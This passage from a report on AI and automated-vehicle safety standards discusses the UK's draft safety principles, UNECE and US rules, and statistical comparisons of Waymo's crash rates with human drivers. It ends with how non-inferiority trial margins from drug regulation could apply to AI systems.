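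The department rejected the average driver as the standard because that average includes people who are impaired, distracted or drunk. It also decided against a standard higher than careful and competent, because nobody had defined one, a higher one would add requirements beyond the international rules, and the extra work would probably delay cars that could make the roads safer.

The first of these reasons is weaker than the others. The department concedes that no clear definition of "careful and competent" emerged from the 2025 responses either, and people in its public workshops found the phrase ambiguous. One participant suggested using the advanced driving exam, which is a higher standard and already has a test. When the Dutch vehicle authority assesses automated lane-keeping systems, it takes a careful and competent driver to be someone good enough to enter the national training programme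 for driving examiners. Such a driver seems more skilled than the ordinary licence-holder most people would picture, so two countries could use the same phrase for different levels of skill.

The international rules are a stronger reason for caution, because a manufacturer that has to meet a special British standard may launch elsewhere first. Whether that delay would lead to more deaths depends on the same assumptions as RAND's estimates for the United States. However, the department cites research by DG Cities suggesting that a higher standard could significantly increase public support. The Act's wording, "equivalent to, or higher than", would allow one.

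### Judging behaviour instead of counting crashes

Some people had asked the department to set a numerical standard, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It declined, partly because trials in Britain will be too small for some years to give statistically significant results. British crash rates also vary between types of road, and some police forces have had trouble collecting local data. Above all, a crash rate can be measured only after cars have driven a long way, and the minister has to decide before then.

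The objection is strongest for deaths, which are rare. For crashes of all kinds, Goodall calculates that driving 222,400 miles without one would show, with 95% confidence, that a car was at least as safe as the model driver. That is a modest distance, but a car exactly as safe as the model driver would average three crashes over it and would have only a 5% chance of having none. A car would have to be considerably safer than the model driver to have a good chance of passing this test.

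The draft instead describes how a careful and competent driver behaves, in ten principles. A self-driving vehicle should:

1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to using the road
2. stay in control at all times, even when something unexpected happens
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably and signal its intentions
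6. improve road safety for everyone, without a disproportionate rise in risk for any group
7. interact safely with other road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision
8. respond safely to the emergency services
9. drive itself only within the limits of its design
10. suit the territory where it operates.

An assessor can check most of these through simulation, track tests and supervised driving on public roads. British driving-test officials and vehicle regulators have already adapted the framework that driving examiners use. The law has a precedent too, since British courts judge careless driving against what they would expect of a competent and careful driver, without asking how often that driver would crash.

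A short driving test works reasonably well for people because the examiner can assume many abilities that the test doesn't check. Someone who gives one cyclist enough room will almost certainly recognise the next, even one carrying a ladder, but software may not. The department expects automated vehicles to do some things differently from humans, which could create new risks in mixed traffic. A car might therefore show every behaviour on the list in testing and still crash more often than a careful person, because of situations that no examiner thought to include.

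The sixth principle differs from most of the others because it concerns results, most of which an assessor cannot observe in advance. Under this principle, an overall improvement in safety may also not be enough. Goodall gives the example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. This might satisfy a simple positive balance of risks, but it could violate the British principle if the department judged the extra risk to pedestrians disproportionate.

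Crash rates matter again after launch, because the minister must publish a report each year on how authorised vehicles perform. The draft says this monitoring will assess both aims of the Act. Outcomes on the road will therefore show whether the behavioural test that decides if a vehicle can enter service was adequate. ITS UK, a transport technology industry body, supports the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements.

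The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The statement was still a draft in late November, when MPs debated driverless vehicles. In *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*, Salisbury (2026) reports that the motor industry's professional body complained that the draft does not cover the competence of the technicians who repair and recalibrate the vehicles. A car that drives carefully when it leaves the factory might not do so after a technician refits a sensor badly.

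The transport minister Simon Lightwood told Parliament that the government planned to present the final statement in 2027 (Lightwood, 2026, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*). Both Houses must approve it before the government can authorise any vehicle under the Act. A later revision would take effect after 40 days unless either House objected. The two aims would still apply, but a government could change how it interprets them with much less scrutiny.

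### The UN and American rules

The international rules that the British department wants to match come from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle regulations also apply in many countries outside Europe. UNECE adopted its regulation on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The Department for Transport quotes the regulation as requiring an automated system to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver".

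UNECE also requires manufacturers to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes both requirements as part of a single central principle in a parallel draft from January. A car could pass the comparison and still fail the unreasonable-risk requirement. If a car drove better than a careful human overall but regularly failed to stop for children on scooters, and its maker could fix this cheaply, leaving the fault in place would surely be unreasonable. But "unreasonable" is vague, and several respondents to the British department doubted that anyone could apply it consistently.

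According to GlobalAutoRegs, the regulation covers buses and lorries as well as cars. The competent and careful driver of a bus is presumably a trained bus driver. The same wording would then set a different standard for each type of vehicle, which seems sensible, but the manufacturer will have to decide how the standards differ.

American law also makes a comparison, but between vehicles. Federal safety standards were written for cars with drivers, and a company whose design does not comply can apply for an exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30113. One ground for exemption requires the company to show that complying would prevent it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as non-exempt vehicles. The transportation secretary must also find that the exemption is in the public interest.

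The word "overall" allows trade-offs between features, as it does in GAMAB. But the section does not specify who is driving the non-exempt vehicle. If the comparison covers only equipment, a driverless car without mirrors might pass because its cameras provide the same view. If it covers how safely the vehicles drive in practice, the company has to compare its software with human drivers, and must still choose which ones.

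### A measurable driver or a better one

The average driver is the easiest human standard to measure, because governments already count crashes and estimate how far people drive. But it is a low standard, since the average includes people who are breaking the law. A careful and competent driver is a better standard but harder to measure. Police may note that a driver who crashed was sober and watching the road, but nobody counts the miles that sober, attentive people drive.

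A regulator could combine the two by measuring the average crash rate on the relevant roads and requiring a driverless car's rate to be at least a third lower, in line with Goodall's estimate. Anyone could check the result. But the one-third figure comes from American drivers in a study that finished collecting data in 2015, and mostly from minor crashes, so it might be badly wrong for deaths on British roads.

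The tenth principle of the British draft says that any comparison with human drivers should use data representative of British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. Someone will still have to estimate how far those drivers travel and how often they crash before a company can make that comparison.

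## Measuring the difference: driverless cars and human drivers

Nearly all the evidence on driverless cars compares them with the average human driver, because that is the easiest comparison to measure. Most of it concerns Waymo. The calculation needs only four numbers, the crashes and miles driven for each group. But companies and police forces keep their records differently, so most of the work is in making sure that crashes and miles are counted the same way for both.

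### Building the comparison

A growing fleet can have more crashes even while its cars drive better. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reported that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles had tripled as the company expanded its fleet, while its crash rate per mile had fallen. Researchers therefore divide crashes by miles driven, which requires mileage data. Since 2021, the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required operators of automated vehicles to report their crashes under a Standing General Order, but not how far they drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. In December 2025, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues wrote in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that only one company, their employer, had released enough data for a rigorous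 comparison.

The word "crash" also has to mean the same thing on both sides. Until June 2025, operators had to report almost any contact, and one report describes a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. In 41% of the collisions Waymo has reported, leaving aside those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Few people would call the police about a bump like that. Waymo therefore concentrates on outcomes that it can identify in both its own reports and police records:

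- an injury of any severity to anyone in the crash
- an airbag going off in any of the vehicles
- an airbag going off in the Waymo car itself
- a serious injury or a death.

Police records also leave out vehicles that nobody touched and treat parked cars as fixed objects, so Waymo removes both from its own count.

NHTSA estimates that human drivers don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. The true number would then be 1/0.68, or 1.47 times, the recorded one, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without the correction, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. But the 32% is a national estimate and could be wrong for any particular city. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that deploy airbags or cause serious injuries. If some of those also go unreported, the comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

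The last adjustment is for location, because some streets are more dangerous than others. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do half their driving in each, so they average 4. If a taxi fleet does 80% of its driving downtown, people driving the same mixture of streets would have 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2 crashes per million miles, so the fair benchmark is 30% higher than the city average. Waymo does this calculation with small map cells instead of two districts. The adjustment can raise or lower the benchmark. Scanlon and colleagues describe a driverless fleet in San Francisco whose early test areas were safer than the county average. After the commercial launch, the fleet drove more in dense districts, and the human crash rate adjusted for its locations was over 30% above the county's.

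Waymo can't make the same adjustment for time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night. If Waymo's taxis drive a larger share of their miles at night than other cars do, the benchmark understates how often human drivers would crash driving the same mix of hours, which biases the comparison against Waymo.

### Why crashes and crashed vehicles must not be mixed

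Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. Together they have driven 200 miles and had one crash, a rate of 0.5 crashes per 100 miles. But two vehicles crashed, so the rate of crashed vehicles is 1 per 100 miles.

Suppose a driverless car travels 100 miles and collides with a car from outside its fleet. Its operator records one crash in 100 miles. Anyone who compares this with 0.5 crashes per 100 miles will conclude that the driverless car crashes twice as often as a person, although every car in the example crashed once in 100 miles.

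Official summaries often count crashes rather than crashed vehicles, so it is easy to compare a driverless fleet's crashed vehicles with the wrong human figure. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, while Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A driverless fleet with 2.5 crashed vehicles per million miles would look about a third worse than human drivers if compared with the crash rate, when it was actually about a quarter better. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both its own cars and human drivers.

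### Waymo's results

In late September 2026, Waymo released figures for its 271.3 million driverless miles through June, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). The figures use the same method as a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). The data include every qualifying crash, whoever caused it.

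Compared with average human drivers covering the same distance in the same places, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes, 82% fewer crashes in which any airbag went off, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. They had about 183 injury crashes, compared with 1,024 expected at the human rate, and 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected. The reduction in serious crashes is uncertain because it is based on only three crashes. A standard calculation that treats the human rate as exactly known gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 85% to 99% for that reduction.

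The rates of injury crashes per million miles differ considerably between cities:

| City | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Most of the variation between cities is in the human benchmarks. Waymo's highest rate is less than twice its lowest, while the highest human benchmark is more than three times the lowest. Waymo's cars have more injury crashes per mile in Atlanta than in Phoenix, yet the percentage reduction is larger in Atlanta because the benchmark there is much higher. An error in a city's benchmark would therefore have a big effect on its percentage reduction.

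The reduction also varies by type of crash. The benchmark predicts 404 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. It predicts 169 rear-end injury crashes, and Waymo had 88, a reduction of only 48%. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and a car hit from behind often has little chance to avoid the crash.

### An independent check

Waymo chose the method, benchmarks and outcomes behind these figures, so an outside study is valuable even if it uses less data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, released one in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined Waymo's driverless operation from 2021 to 2024. It still relied on Waymo for the mileage, since nobody else has it.

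To account for unreported crashes, they removed minor crashes from the driverless side instead of adding missing ones to the human side. They began with 1,692 federal reports from all operators and deleted duplicates, which left 977 separate incidents. They then excluded incidents off public roads, incidents that were not really crashes, and cases where a person had been driving, leaving 736 with a usable description. They asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each of these to the police.

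The answer was yes or maybe for 159 of the crashes, or 22%. This judgement is subjective, but the authors checked it against the federal files, which mentioned police involvement in 68% of the crashes marked yes, 42% of those marked maybe and 16% of those marked no.

Of the 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles. Their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same regions. For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure, though the cities and years differ. Seven of the 64 crashes had injuries of unknown severity. If we add all seven to Waymo's injury crashes and none to the human drivers', the reduction is still about 72%.

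IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the results by city: 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin. The Austin figure means almost nothing because it is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles, compared with the 1.9 predicted by the human rate. One fewer crash would have changed the result to a reduction of almost half. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, with 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

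### Why the San Francisco figures are so far apart

The San Francisco result is harder to dismiss, because Waymo had 25 crashes there in 16 million miles, compared with about 38 expected at the human rate, a reduction of about 35%. Waymo reports a 90% reduction for the city, but its figure covers injury crashes, while the 35% covers all crashes that people would report to the police. Comparing only injury crashes closes part of the gap.

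| Injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco | Waymo's cars | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, through June 2026 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2022–2024 | 0.31 | 1.28 | 76% |

The human rates still differ by a factor of more than five. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Geography probably explains most of the rest. Waymo drove mainly in San Francisco itself during the study period, but Teoh and colleagues took their human rate from the whole urbanised area, which includes surrounding places such as Oakland. Waymo starts from a rate for the county and then raises it to reflect the busy streets its taxis use.

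Waymo's own rate is lower in the IIHS study, partly because the researchers excluded some minor injuries. For example, they left out cases where someone complained of pain but left the scene, because they judged that nobody would have called the police.

The reduction for all crashes may be so small partly because police don't record some minor crashes. In the IIHS data, 53% of crashes involving human drivers in the Bay Area caused an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. Bay Area police probably record fewer minor crashes, though drivers there could also be having unusually violent ones. Unrecorded crashes would make human drivers look safer than they are in comparisons that include crashes of every severity.

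Waymo's benchmark is better for judging how its cars compare with people on the same streets, and IIHS acknowledges that its own region does not match Waymo's. But accepting Waymo's benchmark requires trusting more adjustments. A rough test of how much depends on them is to compare Waymo's current injury rate of 0.67 with the IIHS regional rate, corrected only for unreported crashes. Waymo's rate is then about 64% lower. The choice of benchmark greatly changes the size of Waymo's advantage in San Francisco but doesn't remove it.

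### Insurance claims

Insurance records avoid some of these problems, because injured people and owners of damaged cars have a financial reason to claim. They also give some evidence of responsibility, since people make liability claims against the party they hold responsible. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues compared claims against Waymo over 25.3 million miles with data from Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers. At least three of the six authors work at Waymo.

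According to figures quoted in Human Progress' *Waymo is safer than even the most advanced human driven vehicles*, Waymo's cars had nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, while human drivers would have had 78 and 26 over the same distance. Waymo's totals were 88% and 92% lower, although both of its injury claims were still open.

The study also uses a stricter comparator, human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo (2024) gives the reductions against these newer cars as 86% for property claims and 90% for injury claims. These percentages imply that the newer cars would have had about 64 property claims and 20 injury claims, roughly a fifth fewer than the average car. The percentage reduction in property claims changes little because Waymo's nine claims are a small share of either 78 or 64. Better brakes and newer safety features therefore can't explain much of Waymo's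 advantage, at least in claims.

The size of the reduction is uncertain because there were only two injury claims. The 95% confidence interval for that count runs from about 0.2 to 7.2 claims, so the reduction compared with the average car could be between about 72% and 99%.

### Comparing types of crash instead of rates

All of these studies depend on Waymo's mileage, so they cannot cover companies that don't publish theirs. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) needs no mileage because it compares the kinds of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have. It uses federal reports from every operator and a national sample of police-recorded human crashes. The comparison covers 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024, of which 456 or 576 had no driver on board, depending on the definition. A language model sorted the written descriptions into NHTSA's categories.

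Two differences remained under every definition Jang tried. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 23% to 46% as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, and the share involving a single vehicle was 19% to 56% as large. In rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about an eighth as often as another vehicle hit them.

The mix of crash types does not show how often crashes happen. A fleet that had ten times as many crashes of every type as human drivers would have the same mix. The rear-end ratio is also ambiguous, because a car that brakes abruptly could achieve a low ratio by getting hit more often. Scanlon and colleagues doubt that researchers can use this kind of ratio in place of mileage for driverless cars at all. The IIHS study shows no sign that Waymo's low ratio comes from being hit more often. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's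 cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often per mile than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often, though the second reduction was not statistically significant.

Jang's most useful contribution may be the list of traps in the federal data:

- Waymo and Cruise code driverless operation differently. A researcher who selects the obvious value, "None" for the driver, gets 455 Waymo incidents and one from everyone else.
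- Companies often tow their own cars for reasons other than damage. If a researcher treats any tow as evidence of a serious crash, crashes while reversing seem to take up ten times as large a share for driverless cars as for people. Counting only tows of the other vehicle removes them entirely.
- The companies write the descriptions. In 26 crashes where the recorded contact points show that the driverless car did the striking, the language model agreed in only 7, so Jang used the recorded contact points instead.

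Empty cars also complicate the comparison. A human-driven car always has someone in it who could be injured, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study were empty. The proportion of empty cars matters more as the fleet grows, and Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger.

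In Jang's sample, 28% of sufficiently serious driverless-car crashes injured someone, compared with 44% when the car had passengers and 66% for human drivers. If carrying passengers raised Waymo's injury crashes in the same proportion, its 82% reduction would become about 72%. This estimate is rough, since trips with passengers may also use different roads at different times. Waymo points out that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which airbags went off fell by about as much as crashes with injuries.

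Whether to correct for empty cars depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone deciding whether to ride in a driverless car wants to know the risk with a passenger inside. For a city, it is a real benefit if a car that hits a wall is empty and nobody is hurt, unless the empty trips add enough traffic to cancel that benefit.

### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so it takes far more driving to measure them. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, worked out how much. Like Goodall's calculation for crashes, theirs starts from the easiest case, a car that never kills anyone during the test. If *F* is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below *F*, the car must drive far enough that a car with a rate of *F* would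 have only a 5% chance of getting there without a death:

(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 3/*F*.

Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Putting that in for *F* gives about 275 million miles.

Even a car with a fifth of the human death rate would have only a 55% chance of driving that far without a death. Statisticians call this chance of detecting a real improvement the *power* of the test. One death during the test would raise the distance needed to about 435 million miles, and three deaths to about 711 million.

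Small improvements are much harder to detect than large ones. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if a car's death rate were 20% below the human rate, a test would need 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of detecting the difference, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion. A fleet driving five million miles a week would need over 40 years to reach 11 billion. More data on human drivers would not help much, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from the smaller driverless fleet.

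At the end of June 2026, Waymo was less than four million miles short of 275 million, and it drives millions of miles a week. But passing 275 million miles would not show that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. The calculation requires that no one die over those miles, and the benchmark covers every kind of road and vehicle in the country. The benchmark also counts deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes, a mistake similar to the one in the example of the two colliding cars.

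The IIHS data allow a better estimate. In Waymo's cities, 4,895 vehicles with human drivers were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, excluding freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes by June 2026. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, but it had three crashes with a serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal. The difference from six would be statistically significant only if no more than one was fatal, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer fatal crashes 6% of the time and three or fewer 15% of the time. This is a rough calculation, since the human figure covers wider regions and includes lorries and motorcycles.

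Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to reach a statistically significant result on deaths. Its other evidence is indirect and comes from simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations can show that the software avoids crashes that killed people, but not whether it would cause fatal crashes that a person would have avoided.

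The fall in serious injuries is a stronger reason to expect fewer deaths, because speeding and drunk driving contribute to both. Waymo's cars probably kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do, but nobody can yet reliably estimate how many fewer. Assuming that deaths fall by the same 95% as serious crashes would be a guess.

### Other companies, roads and weather

A regulator cannot use any of these results to judge how safe another company's cars are. The IIHS study found 41 crashes by Cruise's driverless cars that people would probably have reported to the police, but without Cruise's mileage it could not show whether that was many or few. Jang's comparison includes other companies, but Waymo accounts for most of the driverless incidents, and the comparison only describes the types of incidents.

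The comparisons also leave out freeways, where Waymo had driven too little for a separate result. In the IIHS data, 22% of human drivers' crashes in these regions were on interstates and freeways. Freeways have no intersections, so a car that handles intersections far better than people do might have a smaller advantage there. The figures do not cover snow either, because Waymo's cities get almost none. They combine many versions of the software, so they describe Waymo's average record more reliably than its newest release.

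Insurers face this problem when they have to price coverage for a new city before a company has driven there. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, modelled 648 Waymo crashes in four cities to estimate how much an insurer should rely on each city's own record. Each city's record received between 12% and 46% of the weight, and the other cities' data made up the rest. If a city's own record deserves less than half the weight even after millions of miles, a forecast for Boston in January based on Phoenix and Los Angeles deserves a good deal of caution.

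More miles will gradually fill some of these gaps for Waymo. For its competitors, researchers first need to know how far the cars have driven. Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA require every operator to report its mileage by month and location, and say whether a person was supervising. The regulator already collects crash reports, so this would be enough to calculate a crash rate for each company.

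## How much worse a replacement may be

Waymo's rate of injury crashes is so far below that of human drivers that a regulator hardly needs to decide how much worse than a person its cars could be. The decision is harder when a new system performs about as well as what it would replace and its main advantage is something else, such as a lower price. Drug companies are often in this position, and medical researchers have a standard method for it, the non-inferiority trial. It tests whether a new treatment is worse than an existing one by more than a margin the researchers set beforehand.

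### Why finding no difference proves little

Suppose researchers give an old antibiotic to 50 patients and a new one to another 50. The old drug cures 20 patients and the new one cures 17. The gap of 6 percentage points is not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the drugs work equally well. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 13 points in the new drug's favour to 25 points against it, so the trial was too small to establish whether they do. If regulators counted "no significant difference" as success, a company could improve a poor drug's chance of approval by testing it on fewer people.

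A non-inferiority trial avoids this by reversing the burden of proof. An ordinary trial starts from the null hypothesis that the new treatment is no better than its comparator, and the data must overturn it. A non-inferiority trial starts from the null hypothesis that the new treatment is worse by at least the margin, *M*. If *C* is the old drug's cure rate and *T* is the new drug's, the hypotheses are:

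- null: *C* − *T* ≥ *M*
- alternative: *C* − *T* < *M*

A small trial now counts against the company, because it will rarely produce enough evidence to reject the null.

To run the test, researchers calculate the 95% confidence interval for *C* − *T* and look at its upper end, which is roughly the largest shortfall that the data leave plausible. The new drug passes if that figure is below *M*. A drug whose true shortfall is exactly *M* would pass only 2.5% of the time. With a margin of 5 points, some possible results are:

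| Interval for the new drug's shortfall | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −2 to 3 points | Non-inferior |
| −6 to −1 points | Non-inferior, and also better |
| 1 to 4 points | Non-inferior, but also worse |
| −3 to 7 points | Non-inferiority not shown |

The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) includes a case just like the third result. The whole interval is above zero, so the new drug is demonstrably worse than the old one, but it still passes because the loss is smaller than the margin. The agency warns that a non-inferior drug need not be "even nearly as effective" as the drug it was compared with.

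The researchers have to fix the margin in advance because anyone who already knows that the interval ends at 4.2 can choose a margin of 5. The FDA won't accept a company's claim of non-inferiority if the company set out to show that its drug was better, failed, and only then picked a margin. It does allow a company that planned a non-inferiority trial to go on to test whether its drug is better.

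### Where the margin comes from

Researchers mostly use this design when it would be wrong to give anyone a placebo, because an existing drug already prevents death or serious harm. They still need to know that the new drug works better than a placebo, so they work out the margin from older trials that compared the existing drug with a placebo.

The FDA distinguishes two margins. *M1* is the whole effect that the old drug can be relied on to have over a placebo. A new drug that falls short of the old one by *M1* or more might have no effect. *M2* is the largest part of that effect that doctors would accept losing, so it cannot be larger than *M1*.

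Suppose the old drug cures at least 40% of patients and a placebo cures 30%, so *M1* is 10 percentage points. If the new drug must keep at least half of that benefit, *M2* is 5 points. In the trial, the new drug cures 1.5 points fewer patients than the old one, with a confidence interval from 1.2 points better to 4.2 points worse. The new drug passes, because even at the unfavourable end it keeps 5.8 of the 10 points. If the interval had extended to 7 points worse, the new drug would still have beaten a placebo but might have lost too much of the benefit. If it had extended to 11 points worse, the trial would not have shown that the new drug worked.

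The agency estimates *M1* cautiously. It evaluated reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks, against an older drug called streptokinase. Pooled placebo trials suggested that streptokinase reduced deaths by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence bound of 2.1. The FDA used 2.1 as *M1* and decided that a new drug could lose at most half of that benefit. The trial data for reteplase therefore had to rule out an increase in deaths of 1.05 percentage points, and they did.

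*M1* comes from data, but *M2* is a judgement, and the FDA treats it more flexibly. A company that planned to rule out losing more than 50% of the old drug's effect, but could only rule out losing more than 52%, may still win approval. A company that misses *M1* usually won't. EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, objected to *M2* when the agency consulted on a draft in 2010. It called the choice of *M2* subjective and argued that a new drug should only have to meet *M1*, since a company testing against a placebo only has to show an effect above zero.

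The FDA kept *M2*, reasoning that if it is unethical to deny seriously ill patients an effective drug during a trial, a replacement that loses most of the drug's effect would not usually be acceptable either. That seems right, but EFSPI had a point about subjectivity. Heart-disease trials usually require a new drug to preserve 50% of the effect, partly for convenience, because showing that it preserves more would often require impossibly large trials. Europe's medicines regulator, the EMA, wants both clinical and statistical reasons for a margin and says that no single rule can cover every situation.

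These rules were written for showing that a drug works, and the FDA says its guidance does not cover trials of a drug's safety. Applying them directly to an AI system's safety could produce very generous margins, because the margin grows with the benefit the incumbent provides. The nurses' phone line in the earlier example causes 2 harms per million calls. If callers would suffer 10 without advice, the nurses prevent 8, so *M1* is 8. A chatbot that had to preserve half of that benefit could cause 6 harms per million calls, three times as many as the nurses.

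The FDA partly avoids this problem by suggesting a stricter *M2* when the old treatment has a large effect. For a safety test, it makes more sense to start from the number of extra injuries people would accept and use *M1* only as an outer limit.

### When the old treatment didn't work either

A non-inferiority trial usually has no placebo group, so it can't show that the old drug worked this time. The researchers have to assume that its effect is about the same as in the earlier trials. This is the *constancy assumption*, and it can fail if the patients are different or if other care has improved. The FDA gives the example of ACE inhibitors, which reduced deaths from heart failure in trials from before doctors routinely prescribed beta blockers. Nobody knows whether they have the same effect in patients who also take beta blockers. Constancy can fail outside trials too, when the incumbent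 or its surroundings change after the baseline measurement.

Expressing the margin as a ratio can help. Suppose a drug always cuts treatment failures by a quarter. It might reduce them by 20 points in a very ill population, from 80% to 60%, but by only 5 points in a healthier one, from 20% to 15%. A 20-point margin based on the first population would be four times the drug's entire effect in the second. In the placebo trials of streptokinase, death rates were falling even among patients who received the placebo, so the FDA switched to ratios for later clot-dissolving drugs.

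The trial also needs *assay sensitivity*, the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective one. Two drugs can look equally good because both worked or because neither did. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), its version of an international guideline, points out that careless work can make two drugs look more alike. Suppose the old drug cures 40% of patients and the new one 35%, but a fifth of the patients in each group end up taking the other group's drug. The cure rates will then be 39% and 36%, shrinking the gap from 5 points to 3. This mistake makes it harder to show that a new drug is better than the old one, but easier for a worse drug to pass a trial that only has to show it isn't too much worse.

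Tests of AI systems can fail in the same way. If a driverless car and a learner driver each cross an empty car park without hitting anything, that is little evidence of which is safer in traffic. A set of medical questions so easy that almost everyone gets them right will make a poor chatbot look as good as a doctor. One remedy in medicine is to give the new drug, the old drug and a placebo to three separate groups. Under the E10 guidance, a trial meant to show that a drug doesn't cause a particular side effect would ordinarily include another drug that does cause it, to check that the trial could have detected the problem.

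AI developers can often do this more easily than drug companies. They could add a deliberately weakened version of their system to a simulated test and check that it scores worse than the others. If it doesn't, a good score for the candidate means very little.

### What a tight margin costs

The smaller the margin, the more people the trial needs. If the two systems have the same true rate of harm, *p*, the number of people required in each group is approximately:

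*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / *m*²

Here *m* is the margin. The value of *z*₁ depends on how often the researchers are willing to pass a candidate that is worse by the full margin, and it is 1.96 for the usual 2.5%. The value of *z*₂ depends on the trial's power, which is its chance of passing a candidate that is as safe as the incumbent, and it is 1.28 for 90% power.

With a 10% rate of harm and a 2-point margin, the formula gives 0.18 × 10.5 / 0.0004, or about 4,700 people per group. Because the margin is squared, halving it makes the trial four times as large:

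| Margin | People in each group |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 4,700 |
| 1 point | 18,900 |
| 0.5 points | 75,700 |
| 0.1 points | 1.9 million |

If the margin is zero, the formula divides by zero. A candidate that is exactly as safe as the incumbent cannot reliably pass a trial of any size, which is why a rule such as GAMAB is hard to apply statistically.

A safer candidate needs a smaller trial. If its true rate of harm is 9% instead of 10%, a trial with a 2-point margin needs about 2,000 people per group. If its true rate is 11%, the trial needs about 19,700 per group, and a company that suspected this might prefer to improve the system before testing it.

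### Replacing a second radiologist

Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial is the largest to apply this method to medical AI. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram, but many countries are short of radiologists. The trial tested whether software could safely take over much of the second reader's work.

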